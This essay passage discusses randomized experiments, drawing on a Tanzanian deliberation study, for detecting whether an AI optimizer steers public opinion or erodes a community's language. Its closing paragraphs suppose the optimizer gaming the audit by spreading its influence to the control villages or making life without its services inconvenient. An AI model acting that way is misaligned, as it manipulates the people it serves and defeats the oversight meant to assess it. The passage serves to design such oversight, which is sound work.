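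An experiment in Tanzania comes closer to detecting steering. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, polled 2,001 adults about how the country should use newly discovered natural gas. They showed 702 of them, chosen at random, a half-hour video on the options, and invited 401 of those, also chosen at random, to two days of discussion, which 370 attended. The video alone had no significant effect on policy opinions. Discussion increased support for selling the gas abroad and reduced support for paying the revenue directly to households, each by about 0.3 standard deviations.

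Sandefur and colleagues also assigned facilitators to groups at random. If facilitators had been steering, groups would have moved towards their facilitator's opinions, but there was no sign of this. An earlier study in São Tomé and Príncipe had found that leaders did influence the results of public discussions, so this kind of test can detect steering. An auditor could also assign different AI assistants to the assembly's working groups at random. The comparison would fail if all the assistants were copies of one optimizer, since a slant they shared would not produce differences between groups.

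For a culture, the comparison would have to last years. Suppose the people live in 12 villages and choose four by lot to do without the optimizer for a decade. If the share of families speaking the ancestral language at home falls by 5 percentage points in those four and 20 in the others, the optimizer's presence probably accounts for much of the difference. Some of that effect may come from honest help, such as accurate advice about jobs in the city, so the finding would be a reason to investigate how the optimizer acted.

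If the language declined equally everywhere, the optimizer might be harmless, or its influence might have spread to the outside villages. In Tanzania, neighbours of the participants showed no change in their opinions, but children share songs and games with their cousins more readily than adults share views on gas policy. An optimizer could improve its test result by encouraging this sharing, because the measured difference shrinks as the outside villages become more like the rest. It could also make life without its services so inconvenient that families moved away. The arrangement would also be unfair to the four villages if the services they gave up included good medical advice.

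Members in the outside villages would still judge Switch by standards the optimizer had shaped less, which partly answers the reflexivity problem. Their opinion should not automatically prevail, since their decade has been different and they may know less about what Switch has done for the children. But if they reject it and everyone else approves, the people has good reason to reopen the question. The four villages may also still have teachers who could staff the schools if the answer were Keep.
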